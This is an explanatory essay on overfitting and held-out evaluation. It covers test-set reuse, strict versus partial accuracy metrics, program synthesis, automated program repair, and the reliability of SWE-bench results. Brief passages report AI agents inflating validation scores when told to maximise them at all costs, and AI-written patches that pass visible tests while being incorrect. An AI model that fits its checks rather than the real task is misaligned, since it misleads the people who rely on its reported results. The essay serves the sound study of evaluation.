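Suppose a model fails a fraction p of all the worlds that a generator could produce. If eight withheld worlds are independent draws from that generator, the model passes all of them with probability (1 - p)⁸. The largest failure rate compatible with a perfect record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

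(1 - p)⁸ = 0.05

1 - p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.688

p ≈ 0.312

A model that fails 31 percent of worlds still has a 5 percent chance of passing all eight withheld worlds. GPT-5.4's model with the faulty X5 rule failed two of its eight. If its true failure rate were 25 percent, it would pass all of another eight about 10 percent of the time.

The limit falls below 10 percent after 29 worlds without a failure, below 5 percent after 59, and below 1 percent after 299. Lee applies a slightly stricter, two-sided version of the calculation to the 250 correct sequences and gets a minimum accuracy of 98.5 percent. That version would raise the limit for eight worlds to 37 percent.

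The rows of a world share an intervention, so they tend to pass or fail together, and counting them as independent tests would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. With eight worlds of ten rows each, 80 independent passes would put the limit at 3.7 percent. ReplaySCM's worlds aren't fully independent either, since rows with the same label in different worlds share the random thresholds that help set their root values. And p, like ε in the learning bound, applies only to cases from the same source, so a model with a low p could still fail every time under a rare intervention.

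### Why reusing withheld data weakens the test

The calculation also assumes that the withheld worlds were not used to choose the model. Suppose a modeller has 20 candidates that each fail 31.2 percent of worlds, independently of one another. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing all eight withheld worlds, so the chance that at least one does is 1 - 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the modeller picks the candidate with the best held-out score, it will usually have a perfect record on those eight worlds despite failing almost a third of worlds overall.

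If the modeller fixed the list in advance, the correction is simple. Dividing the allowed 5 percent among 20 candidates raises the limit on p from 31 to 53 percent. Revision is harder to correct for, because each new candidate depends on how earlier ones scored. In the extreme case, a modeller learns that a rule failed at 0000, changes its output there and runs the test again, which turns the withheld row into a training row.

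Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to limit the damage from reusing withheld data by limiting what the modeller learns from it. If the modeller has received k yes-or-no answers from the withheld data, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the process could have led to at most 2^k candidates. If each candidate would mislead with probability at most β, the final one misleads with probability at most 2^k β. For eight worlds and β = 0.05, this bound is 0.8 after four answers. After five it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

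Their algorithm Thresholdout lets a modeller reuse larger withheld sets for more questions. It compares a model's average result on the training data with its average on the withheld data. If the two are close, the modeller learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the modeller receives a value with random noise added. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of withheld examples, n, as long as at most on the order of n² questions reveal overfitting. A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers arbitrary yes-or-no questions. It relies on failures being rare, so that a short description can record all the answers. A train-exact model has a perfect training score, so any substantial failure on withheld data reveals overfitting and counts towards Thresholdout's limit.

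*The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects to the n² limit and proposes a different mechanism for confirming hypotheses that scientists formed on separate data. A more recent reply, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), tries to explain why machine learning researchers have reused test sets for years with little apparent harm. It suggests that successful strategies have short descriptions and so carry little information about the withheld data. Roth also co-wrote the 2015 paper. In the 2026 experiments, an AI agent developed models using validation scores, and a fresh agent without access to the validation data largely matched its results from a 32-token summary. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores.

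That reassurance has limits. Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on untouched data. Their guarantees also need large test sets. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 submissions, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With eight examples, the same formula gives margins of 59 points for the first model and more than 100 for the seventh improvement. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adds that reporting only improvements offers less protection when a benchmark has several tasks. Deliberate attacks produced more false winners when the feedback included results for each task than when it gave only a new best total.

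Batzoglou avoids the problem in the ReplaySCM experiments by keeping withheld worlds out of the prompts, the selection of answers and the decisions to retry. A modeller who needs withheld data to choose between candidates can use one part of the data to choose and the other to test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeating this split many times and combining the results, so that each example can be used for choosing in some rounds and testing in others. If eight worlds are split only once, into two groups of four, passing all four test worlds is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent.

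## Strict and partial measures of accuracy

A train-exact model can get one value or hundreds wrong on a held-out test, and how serious the failure looks depends on the measure. A strict measure gives credit only if every scored value is right, while a partial measure gives credit for the share of values, tests or worlds that are right. For example, GPT-5.4's answer to the X5 problem gets 97 percent on one held-out measure and zero on another.

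### From cells to whole models

A cell is the value of one variable in one row, and the scored cells are those that the model computes. Cell accuracy is the simplest measure:

cell accuracy = scored cells that match the record / all scored cells

Batzoglou builds the stricter measures from a yes-or-no result for each world w:

E_w = 1 if every scored cell in w matches the record, otherwise 0

TrainWorldExact = average of E_w over the training worlds

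HeldoutWorldExact = average of E_w over the withheld worlds

TrainExact = 1 if E_w = 1 for every training world, otherwise 0

HeldoutExact = 1 if TrainExact = 1 and E_w = 1 for every withheld world, otherwise 0

A benchmark's score on each measure is the average over its problems. A model that passes every withheld world but misses a training cell scores 0 on HeldoutExact, since the training data already refute it. HeldoutWorldExact doesn't require the model to fit the training data, so it can be higher than TrainExact. On the hidden-order problems, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.697 on HeldoutWorldExact and 0.628 on TrainExact.

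GPT-5.4's answer to the X5 problem scores as follows:

| Measure | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cell accuracy | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Share of worlds exact | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Strict score | 1 | 0 |

The score of 0.970 overstates how close the model is to correct, because it averages X5 with every other computed variable, over whatever configurations the withheld worlds contain. On X5's truth table, the formula is right in 13 of 16 configurations (81 percent), but a rule that always outputs 0 would be right in 10 without using any parent. A partial score means little without a baseline like this. The strict score also omits useful information, since GPT-5.4 found all four parents of X5 but received the same 0 that an unreadable submission would get.

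### Why errors from one wrong rule cluster

If each cell were right with probability p, independently of the others, a world with n scored cells would be exact with probability p^n. ReplaySCM's ordinary worlds have ten to twelve rows. For a ten-row world with four computed variables, n is 40, and a cell accuracy of 0.970 gives

0.970^40 ≈ 0.30

GPT-5.4's model got 0.750 of its withheld worlds exactly right. If errors were independent, that rate would require worlds to have about nine scored cells each, but a single computed variable alone contributes at least ten.

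The errors aren't independent, because X5's formula fails every time one of three configurations occurs, and only then. One of these configurations may appear in several rows of one world and in none of another, and each wrong X5 can also make downstream variables wrong.

Cell accuracy is a poor guide to how many worlds a model gets exactly right. Eight worlds with 40 scored cells each have 320 cells in total, so an accuracy of 0.970 means about ten errors. HeldoutWorldExact would be 0.875 if all ten were in one world, but 0 if every world had at least one.

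### Success among the answers that fit

Batzoglou also reports how often train-exact answers pass every withheld world:

success among train-exact answers = answers with HeldoutExact = 1 / answers with TrainExact = 1

On the 250 hidden-order problems, this rate ranks GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the opposite order from the overall rate.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Train-exact answers | 157 | 46 |
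| Of those, exact on every withheld world | 73 | 30 |
| Overall rate (of 250) | 0.292 | 0.120 |
| Rate among train-exact answers | 0.465 | 0.652 |

The overall rate is the one to use when choosing a system for a new problem, because it includes problems where the system finds nothing that fits. The second rate is for someone who already has a train-exact model and wants to know whether to trust it. It is a poor way to compare the systems' skill, because Gemini's 46 problems may have been mostly easy ones. A fair comparison would use only problems that both systems fitted.

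Failures cluster at this level too. GPT-5.4's train-exact answers got 84.3 percent of withheld worlds right on average. If worlds failed independently at the same rate, about 26 percent of those answers would pass all eight, but 46.5 percent did. The other 84 answers missed 2.3 worlds each on average. The X5 answer missed two, which is close to that average.

### Right parents and wrong rules

Many causal benchmarks score the graph, the set of arrows from parents to the variables they affect. The usual partial measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of submitted arrows that are true) and recall (the share of true arrows that the answer includes).

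F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system has 14 true arrows, and an answer includes 13 of them plus one false arrow. Its precision and recall are both 13/14, so its F1 is 0.93. But it fails the strict measure, which Batzoglou calls an exact parent map, because that measure requires the right parents for every variable.

On the hidden-order problems, GPT-5.4 had an average parent F1 of 0.891, but only 28.0% of its answers had an exact parent map. Its answers had an average of 3.35 arrows missing, added or reversed. Any wrong parent can change what a model predicts under some intervention, so a graph with an F1 near 0.9 is usually not good enough for exact replay.

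An exact parent map doesn't guarantee correct rules either, as X5 shows. Batzoglou therefore also counts the answers in which every rule matches the true rule on every configuration. GPT-5.4 gave 48 such answers, compared with 70 that had an exact parent map.

Seventy-three answers met the strict HeldoutExact measure by passing every training and withheld world. They include the 48 answers whose rules were all correct, since a fully correct model must pass. The other 25, about a third of the 73, had at least one wrong rule, and 19 of those had at least one wrong set of parents.

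### Test cases in code benchmarks

Code evaluation has the same two kinds of score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 programming problems and ran each generated program on test cases, with an average of 21.2 per problem in the test set. They reported two measures:

test-case average = average over problems of the share of test cases passed

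strict accuracy = share of problems on which the program passes every test case

The best model in Hendrycks and colleagues' main comparison, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, had a test-case average of 10.15 percent and a strict accuracy of 1.12 percent. On competition problems, it passed an average of 6.54 percent of the tests but solved none of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the partial measure because strict accuracy might not show improvements in models this weak. They expected that later research might use only strict accuracy.

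OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, did the same in 2021. Practice in 2026 varies. ReplaySCM, for example, reports strict and partial scores side by side.

The two APPS measures can rank models differently. On the 3,000 interview-level problems, GPT-Neo passed more tests than GPT-2, a smaller model (9.85 against 9.11 percent), but solved fewer problems (17 against 21). A difference of four problems is too small to show which model is better, which is a common difficulty with strict scores when success is rare.

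A program can also get partial credit without solving the problem. Some APPS problems have only "YES" and "NO" as possible outputs, so a program that always prints "NO" passes every test where that is the answer.

Strict accuracy is only as demanding as the tests, and some APPS problems have just two. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 programs by GPT-Neo that passed both tests on such problems and found that 8 were wrong. They reported a false-positive rate below 1 percent because they divided those 8 by the 886 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not correctly solved. The relevant figure for judging whether a passing program is correct is 8 out of 12. On problems with three tests, one in six passing programs was wrong.

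### Models that may abstain

Some outcomes can't be predicted from the evidence, so a score needs a rule for handling them. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) faced this problem in *Tycho* with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player isn't told. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, chooses an action and sees the next grid. In the Tycho system, a language model can write a Python simulator of the game while playing it.

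Tycho's verifier replays recorded actions through the simulator and compares each predicted grid with the real one. The simulator may mark cells as unknown. The verifier accepts a prediction if it gives a value for at least one cell and every value it gives is correct. The verifier also allows a few alternative grids where the display is ambiguous. Coverage is the share of cells for which the simulator gives a value. A strict match requires all 4,096 cells to be predicted correctly.

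In one game, ls20, the verifier accepted all 394 scored transitions of the final simulator, but only 374 (94.92 percent) were exact under the strict full-grid measure. The other 20 were all in the last level, where fog hides most of the map, and in each one the simulator abstained on at least one cell. Coverage was 99.97 percent, so the whole difference between the two measures came from roughly 500 unknown cells out of 1.6 million.

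Some of those abstentions were justified, because no simulator could predict what terrain the fog would uncover. A strict score still counts them the same as wrong guesses. But the simulator also abstained when the player returned to places already uncovered, because it didn't store what the fog had revealed. Lehmann and colleagues count that as a fault in the model. This fault lowers the strict score but leaves the acceptance rate at 100 percent.

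Accepting partial predictions also lets a weak simulator avoid errors by committing to one safe cell and abstaining on the rest. In the version of Tycho that repairs simulators automatically, coverage below 0.75 therefore triggers a repair even if every committed cell is right. The player's figure in ls20 occupies 25 cells, or 0.6 percent of the grid, so a simulator could still abstain on the player in every frame and stay above 99 percent coverage.

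Cell accuracy can be misleading in these games because most of a grid may stay the same after a move. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both played and maintained its own simulators, the final versions were right on 90.2 percent of the cells they predicted. The verifier accepted only 22.24 percent of their transitions, and 6.9 percent were strictly exact. The verifier left out transitions in which neither the real grid nor the predicted one changed, which would have been easy to get right.

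Even full acceptance shows only that a simulator matches the game in the situations the recorded actions reached. Lehmann and colleagues compared the ls20 simulator with the game's source code and found that the simulator had no rule for losing a life. The 394 transitions came from successful attempts, so none of them tested that rule. In another game, sk48, a simulator repeatedly reproduced the observed moves exactly, but the system never identified the goal and completed no level in 314 actions.

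### Strict scores and sudden jumps

Strict scores have also been central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps resulted from the choice of metric.

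Their argument uses p^n again. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability of about p^L. A steady rise in p then looks sudden:

| Each value right | All 5 right | All 40 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.96 |

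With a few hundred test questions, the 0.0001 in the last column would almost certainly show up as zero, and the ability would seem to be missing.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of scoring arithmetic by OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Under exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created a jump in image classifiers' scores by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly.

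The 2022 paper tried to rule this explanation out by showing that three tasks still had jumps under metrics that give partial credit for text similar to the reference answer, including BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and a version of ROUGE are sharp metrics too. BLEU can give 0 to a perfect three-word answer because it looks for matching runs of four words.

Later work found jumps that are harder to attribute to the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures, the probability a model gave to the correct option and the squared error of its probabilities. Like accuracy, both began to improve only once training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token in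 the answer. Models trained on addition still split into a good group and a bad group, so the cut-off in exact match wasn't the only cause of the split. But a single bad token makes the largest loss high, so the result doesn't establish that the average loss across tokens would show the same split.

A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, questions how Schaeffer and colleagues detected jumps in BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the range of results by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models get 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the score is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The choice of accuracy metric probably explains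 many of the reported jumps, but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that real jumps are impossible, and they acknowledge that token errors aren't independent.

Independence matters even more for models made of explicit rules. The p^L argument describes many small errors that gradually become rarer, but a single wrong rule can cause many errors, and correcting it removes them all at once. If X5's formula was the only source of error in GPT-5.4's answer, replacing it with the true rule would raise held-out cell accuracy from 0.970 to 1 and HeldoutExact from 0 to 1. The jump in HeldoutExact would reflect a real change in what the model computes, which the three-point rise in cell accuracy understates.

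The strict score can also miss an improvement. If a model has two faulty rules that each cause held-out errors, correcting one of them leaves HeldoutExact at 0, but the share of rules that are right on every configuration would rise. On the hidden-order problems, that share averaged 0.689 for GPT-5.4, although only 0.192 of its answers had every rule right. A benchmark's designer can compute this share because they know the true rules, but a biologist with only a table of measurements can't.

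## Programs that pass every example or test

Programming by example helps people who know what a program should do but can't write it. They give the computer a few inputs with the outputs they want, and a synthesiser searches for a program that produces those outputs. The user would recognise a wrong result, but the synthesiser can check a program only against the examples.

### One example and many programs

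*Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* describes a user who wants to extract the years from a column of text. The user fills in the first row and leaves the rest to the synthesiser. At least five programs fit that row:

| Program | Missing page numbers, 1993 | 64-67, 1995 | 1992 (1-27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1993 | 64 | 1992 |
| Last number | 1993 | 1995 | 27 |
| First number after a comma | 1993 | 1995 | nothing |
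| Always "1993" | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| First four-digit number | 1993 | 1995 | 1992 |

Only the last program extracts all three years. Even three examples wouldn't settle the matter, because "first number above 1,000" also fits every row.

Users don't want to type many examples. Microsoft refused to release Flash Fill, which completes spreadsheet columns in Excel, until it could learn common tasks from one example. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* reports that realistic tasks can leave about 10^100 programs that fit the examples. The number can get this large because the choices for each part of a program multiply. If a program assembled its output from 20 pieces and had 100,000 ways to produce each piece, there would be (10^5)^20 = 10^100 combinations. Many such programs give identical outputs, so the number of different functions is smaller.

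### How ranking picks a program

PROSE, Microsoft's library for programming by example, ranks the programs that fit by a hand-written score that favours shorter and simpler programs. This sometimes picks the wrong one. A user who wanted to put "Dr." in front of some names gave the example "Dr. Rebecca", and PROSE turned the next name into "Do. Oliver". Its program wrote a D, copied the first letter of the name in lower case, and then added the full stop and the name. The score penalised fixed text and favoured programs that copy the start of the input, so copying the "r" from "Rebecca" ranked above writing a fixed "r". A ranking learned from data, but still based only on the program's structure, made the same mistake.

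*Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* proposes also looking at what each program does. Copying overlapping parts of the input, as the "Do. Oliver" program does, is a sign of error. A program's outputs for the rows the user hasn't labelled are also informative. If most look like first names and one looks like a whole sentence, the program is probably wrong. The system scores each program by a weighted sum of its features, using learned weights, and treats the program's probability as proportional to the exponential of that score. It then adds the probabilities of all programs that produce the same outputs and returns the most probable outputs.

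The researchers tested this on 447 string-editing problems. They added examples to each problem until a correct program was among PROSE's 1,000 best candidates. One example was enough for 91 percent of the problems. Every failure therefore came from choosing the wrong candidate. Choosing at random solved 13.7 percent of the problems, and PROSE solved 76.4 percent. The new ranking solved 83.5 percent of problems it had not seen in training, although PROSE's developers had tuned its scoring by hand on the same collection of problems. On 488 text-extraction problems, the improvement was smaller, from 65.8 to 69.2 percent.

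Ranking works because many users want similar things. It adds no evidence about what a particular user wants, so someone with an unusual request will tend to get the program that other users usually want.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Sometimes a user can write a specification, a logical statement of what the program must do on every input. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses the specification to produce examples as it needs them:

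1. A learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far. At the start there are none.
2. A verification oracle, such as an automatic theorem prover, checks the program against the specification for every possible input.
3. If the program is correct, the process stops. Otherwise the oracle returns a counterexample, which is an input where the program is wrong, together with a correct output.
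4. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and goes back to step 1.

Suppose the specification asks for the larger of two numbers, x and y. The language contains the two variables, addition and "if" statements that compare numbers. A learner that tries shorter programs first could proceed like this:

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (0, 1) | 1 |
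| 2 | y | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | x + y | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | if x > y then x else y | none | |

Each wrong candidate fitted every example available when the learner proposed it. If the language also included the constant 1, the program that always outputs 1 would fit all three counterexamples. The learner would then need at least one more counterexample, such as (2, 0), to rule it out.

### Why a richer language can make synthesis harder

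*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) defines the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the allowed language that fit the current examples but violate the specification. Adding programs to the language can never reduce this number, because every wrong program that fitted before still fits.

They also prove no-free-lunch theorems about how many counterexamples a learner needs. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs and |Y| the number of possible outputs. If a deterministic learner receives at most m counterexamples, its final program depends only on which ones it receives and in what order. The number of possible sequences is at most

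t = sum over i from 0 to m of |Y|^i × |X|! / (|X| - i)!

A language that can express more than t functions therefore contains some function that the learner never reaches. The learner fails on a specification that only this function satisfies, even though a different learner could solve the problem by guessing that function first.

Rules with four on/off inputs, like the one for X5, have |X| = 16 and |Y| = 2. For m = 3 the sum is 27,873, which is less than the number of such functions, 65,536. So for every learner there is at least one of these functions that it can't find with three counterexamples, even if the oracle chooses the most helpful ones.

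Padhi and colleagues describe two extreme languages. If the language can express only one function, the learner needs no examples, but it can solve only the problems that function solves. If the language can express every function, then for every learner some problem requires an example for every possible input. An unhelpful oracle can force this outcome by always choosing an input it hasn't used yet and giving an output that differs from the candidate function's. With four on/off inputs, the learner would have to see all sixteen rows of the truth table.

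To measure the effect, Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Each problem asked for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time a program repeats a loop and helps prove the program correct. The researchers used six languages of increasing power, from one that allowed only equalities to one with arbitrary integer arithmetic. As the language grew, every tool failed on more problems that it could solve with a smaller language. When the researchers added multiplication by constants, for example, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 such problems.

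A richer language also takes longer to search, which could explain the failures without any overfitting. To check, the researchers counted the rounds that one tool, LoopInvGen, needed on problems it solved with more than one language. It was slower with the richer language in 65 percent of the comparisons. Of those slower runs, 67 percent took the same number of rounds, so the larger search space was probably the main cause. Another 27 percent took more rounds, which suggests that the tool was proposing more wrong candidates. On one problem, switching from the smallest language that worked to the largest increased the number of rounds from 19 to 88 and the time from 0.32 to 68 seconds.

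Their remedy is to search small languages before large ones. One version runs several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different language. Another, called hybrid enumeration, interleaves the languages in a single search and never generates the same program twice. With hybrid enumeration, LoopInvGen solved 117 problems from a 2018 synthesis competition in 429 seconds. The competition's winner, a specially tuned version of LoopInvGen, solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

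In this setting a wrong candidate wastes time, but the oracle keeps it from becoming the final answer. Programming by example has no such check. When the examples are the whole specification, every program that fits them counts as correct, so Padhi and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of overfitting.

### Repairing programs until the tests pass

Most software has tests but no complete logical specification. Automated program repair tools take a faulty program and its tests, then search for a change that makes every test pass. In early evaluations, researchers often judged the resulting patches with the same tests the tool had used to find them.

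In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested two program repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and an automatic tool generated most of the other, which covered every branch of a correct solution. The researchers gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and kept the other suite for judging the patches.

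GenProg patched about 60 percent of the programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, and TrpAutoRepair patched 57 percent. The median patch from each tool passed only 75 percent of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break something than to fix something. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the difference from the tools was not statistically significant.

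One patch shows how this happens. A student's function for finding the median of three numbers gave no answer when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. For this example, Smith and colleagues swapped the suites and gave GenProg the six automatically generated tests. Its patch made the function return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, unless an earlier check had already returned an answer. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was indeed the median. The patched program passed all six, but it did worse than the original on the instructor's tests:

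| Input | Median | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8, wrong |
| 6, 8, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2, wrong |

With a different random seed, GenProg found a patch that is correct for every input. It returns the third number only after ruling out the other two. Smith and colleagues criticise the student's equality checks, which the patch keeps, but those checks are correct because when two of three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median. Both patches passed the same six tests, so the tests could not distinguish the correct patch from the incorrect one.

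### Repairs derived from constraints

GenProg and TrpAutoRepair delete and copy pieces of code until a version of the program passes the tests. Semantics-based tools are more systematic. Angelix, for example, picks out a suspicious expression, works out what values it would need for the tests to pass, and synthesises a replacement that produces those values. The constraints still come from the tests, so they don't cover behaviour that the tests don't check.

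Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, applied the two-suite design to Angelix and three other repair tools. They used 315 of the student programs and several hundred programs from coding contests, where the organisers keep some tests hidden. Angelix patched 81 programs in each collection, but 61 of the student patches (75 percent) and 44 of the contest patches (54 percent) failed at least one held-out test. The other tools had higher failure rates on both collections.

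The two 75 percent figures measure different things. Smith and colleagues found that the median patch passed 75 percent of its held-out tests, which is a partial measure. The Angelix figure is the share of patches that failed a strict measure.

Smith and colleagues found that more thorough training tests produced better patches. Le and colleagues saw little sign of this when they gave the tools 25, 50 or 75 percent of the training tests. But their figures for Angelix on the contest programs suggest an effect. The share of overfitted patches was 88 percent with a quarter of the tests, 79 percent with three quarters and 54 percent with all of them.

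### AI-written patches on a coding benchmark

The same question applies to AI coding tools tested on SWE-bench. Each task gives a tool a real software project and a description of a problem that the project's developers have since fixed. The tool writes a patch, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if selected tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked.

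Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 passing patches from three tools that were among the best at the time. SWE-bench had run only the test files that the developers changed when fixing the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' test files, 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) failed.

They then looked for differences that the developers' tests didn't cover. Their tool, PatchDiff, compares each AI-written patch with the developers' own fix by using a language model to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6 percent, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these.

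One of the differences came from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with real coordinates produced an imaginary-coordinate error. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. The AI-written patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because none of the benchmark's tests for this task tried an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off, but PatchDiff generated a test that did.

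A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the problem description didn't specify what should happen. If the sample is representative, the benchmark overstated the tools' success rates by about 6 percentage points. That estimate counts only the clearly incorrect patches as failures, so it would be higher if some of the uncertain ones were wrong.

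In ReplaySCM, any disagreement with the true rule is an error, but a software bug can have several acceptable fixes, so a stricter test can reject a good patch for differing from the developers' fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how researchers judge patches and found both bad patches that were accepted and good patches that were rejected. The SWE-ABS project strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Before that evaluation, its developers had to revise or remove the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the original fix. OpenAI likewise found existing tests that required things the problem description never mentioned.

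AI tools often write both a patch and its tests, and they can build the same misunderstanding into both. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which models' patches had to pass model-written tests before being run on withheld ones. The models then revised their patches using the results of the visible tests.

| Model | Patches | Passed the visible tests | Of those, failed the withheld tests |
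|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | first attempt | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | first attempt | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision raised the number of Claude's patches that passed both sets of tests from 179 to 187. But it also raised the number that passed only the visible tests by 14, so passing those tests became weaker evidence that a patch was right. Newer models may have different rates.

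### Recovering a controller's program from recordings

Factories and power plants rely on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as pumps and valves. Some have run for decades, and their owners no longer have the source code but often have recordings of the inputs and outputs.

In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude to reconstruct such programs from recordings. A controller works in repeated cycles called scans. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs its program once and sets its outputs. Claude received a summary of 4,000 scans, each lasting a tenth of a second, and wrote a program. Chang and Khan's software replayed the recorded inputs through that program and reported any mismatches. Claude could request at most three of these checks.

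Of the reconstructions of 47 programs from public collections, 43 reproduced the whole recording exactly. On new random inputs, the reconstructions got all outputs right in 94 percent of scans on average, but only 25 of the 45 in this test were right on every scan. Therefore, at least 16 reconstructions matched their recording perfectly but made a mistake on the new inputs.

In an earlier trial with three artificial controllers, one controller used a timer set to 1.5 seconds, but Claude's version used 1 second. Claude's version matched the recording exactly but was right on only 70 percent of scans in the held-out test. The recording showed only that the delay was longer than some minimum. Suppose a pump starts after a sensor has been on continuously for a set delay. If the sensor never stays on for more than 0.9 seconds in the recording, the pump never starts, so delays of 1 second, 1.5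 seconds and an hour all fit. A single two-second signal would show the pump starting after 1.5 seconds and determine the delay to within about one scan.

Chang and Khan also tried inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault or a counter reaching its maximum. Average agreement across the 47 programs fell to 83 percent. For one reconstruction, of a pulse generator, agreement fell from 100 to 13 percent.

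They then took the 31 programs that had made mistakes on these inputs and gave new Claude agents one such recording in addition to the original. On another such recording that no agent had seen, average agreement rose from 80 to 98 percent, and 20 of the 31 programs were exactly right. This is good evidence that the original recordings lacked the necessary information, because the new agents used the same model family and procedure.

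More data helped less with a conventional algorithm that builds a finite state machine. It matched 97 percent of scans in the original recordings but only 40 percent on new random inputs. When Chang and Khan gave it the extra recordings for the 31 programs, it still matched only 44 percent on unseen recordings. The algorithm has no way to represent a timer, so it represents a three-second delay as 30 separate states and can't express a delay that wasn't in its recordings. Chang and Khan point out that they used a textbook version, and that an algorithm designed for timers might do better.

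Claude might also have remembered these public programs from its training data. To check, Chang and Khan replaced ten of them with altered versions under the original names. Claude's reconstructions agreed with the altered programs on 98 percent of held-out scans and with the originals on 41 percent, so Claude was working from the recordings.

### Game strategies recovered from a network's weights

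*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) looked for this kind of failure and didn't find it. The study used small neural networks that play a repeated game with two possible actions. Each network follows a strategy that a finite state machine can describe, such as copying the opponent's last move. Crayton asked a DeepSeek model to write down that machine.

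Crayton expected some answers to match the network for the first few rounds and then diverge, so Crayton compared each answer with the network on all 2,047 sequences of up to ten opponent moves. Of 66 answers, 62 matched on every sequence, and 61 of those had the same structure as the smallest machine for the strategy. No answer matched on sequences of up to three moves and then failed on longer ones. The one substantive failure was a machine with 36 states for a strategy that needed two, and it was already wrong after two rounds.

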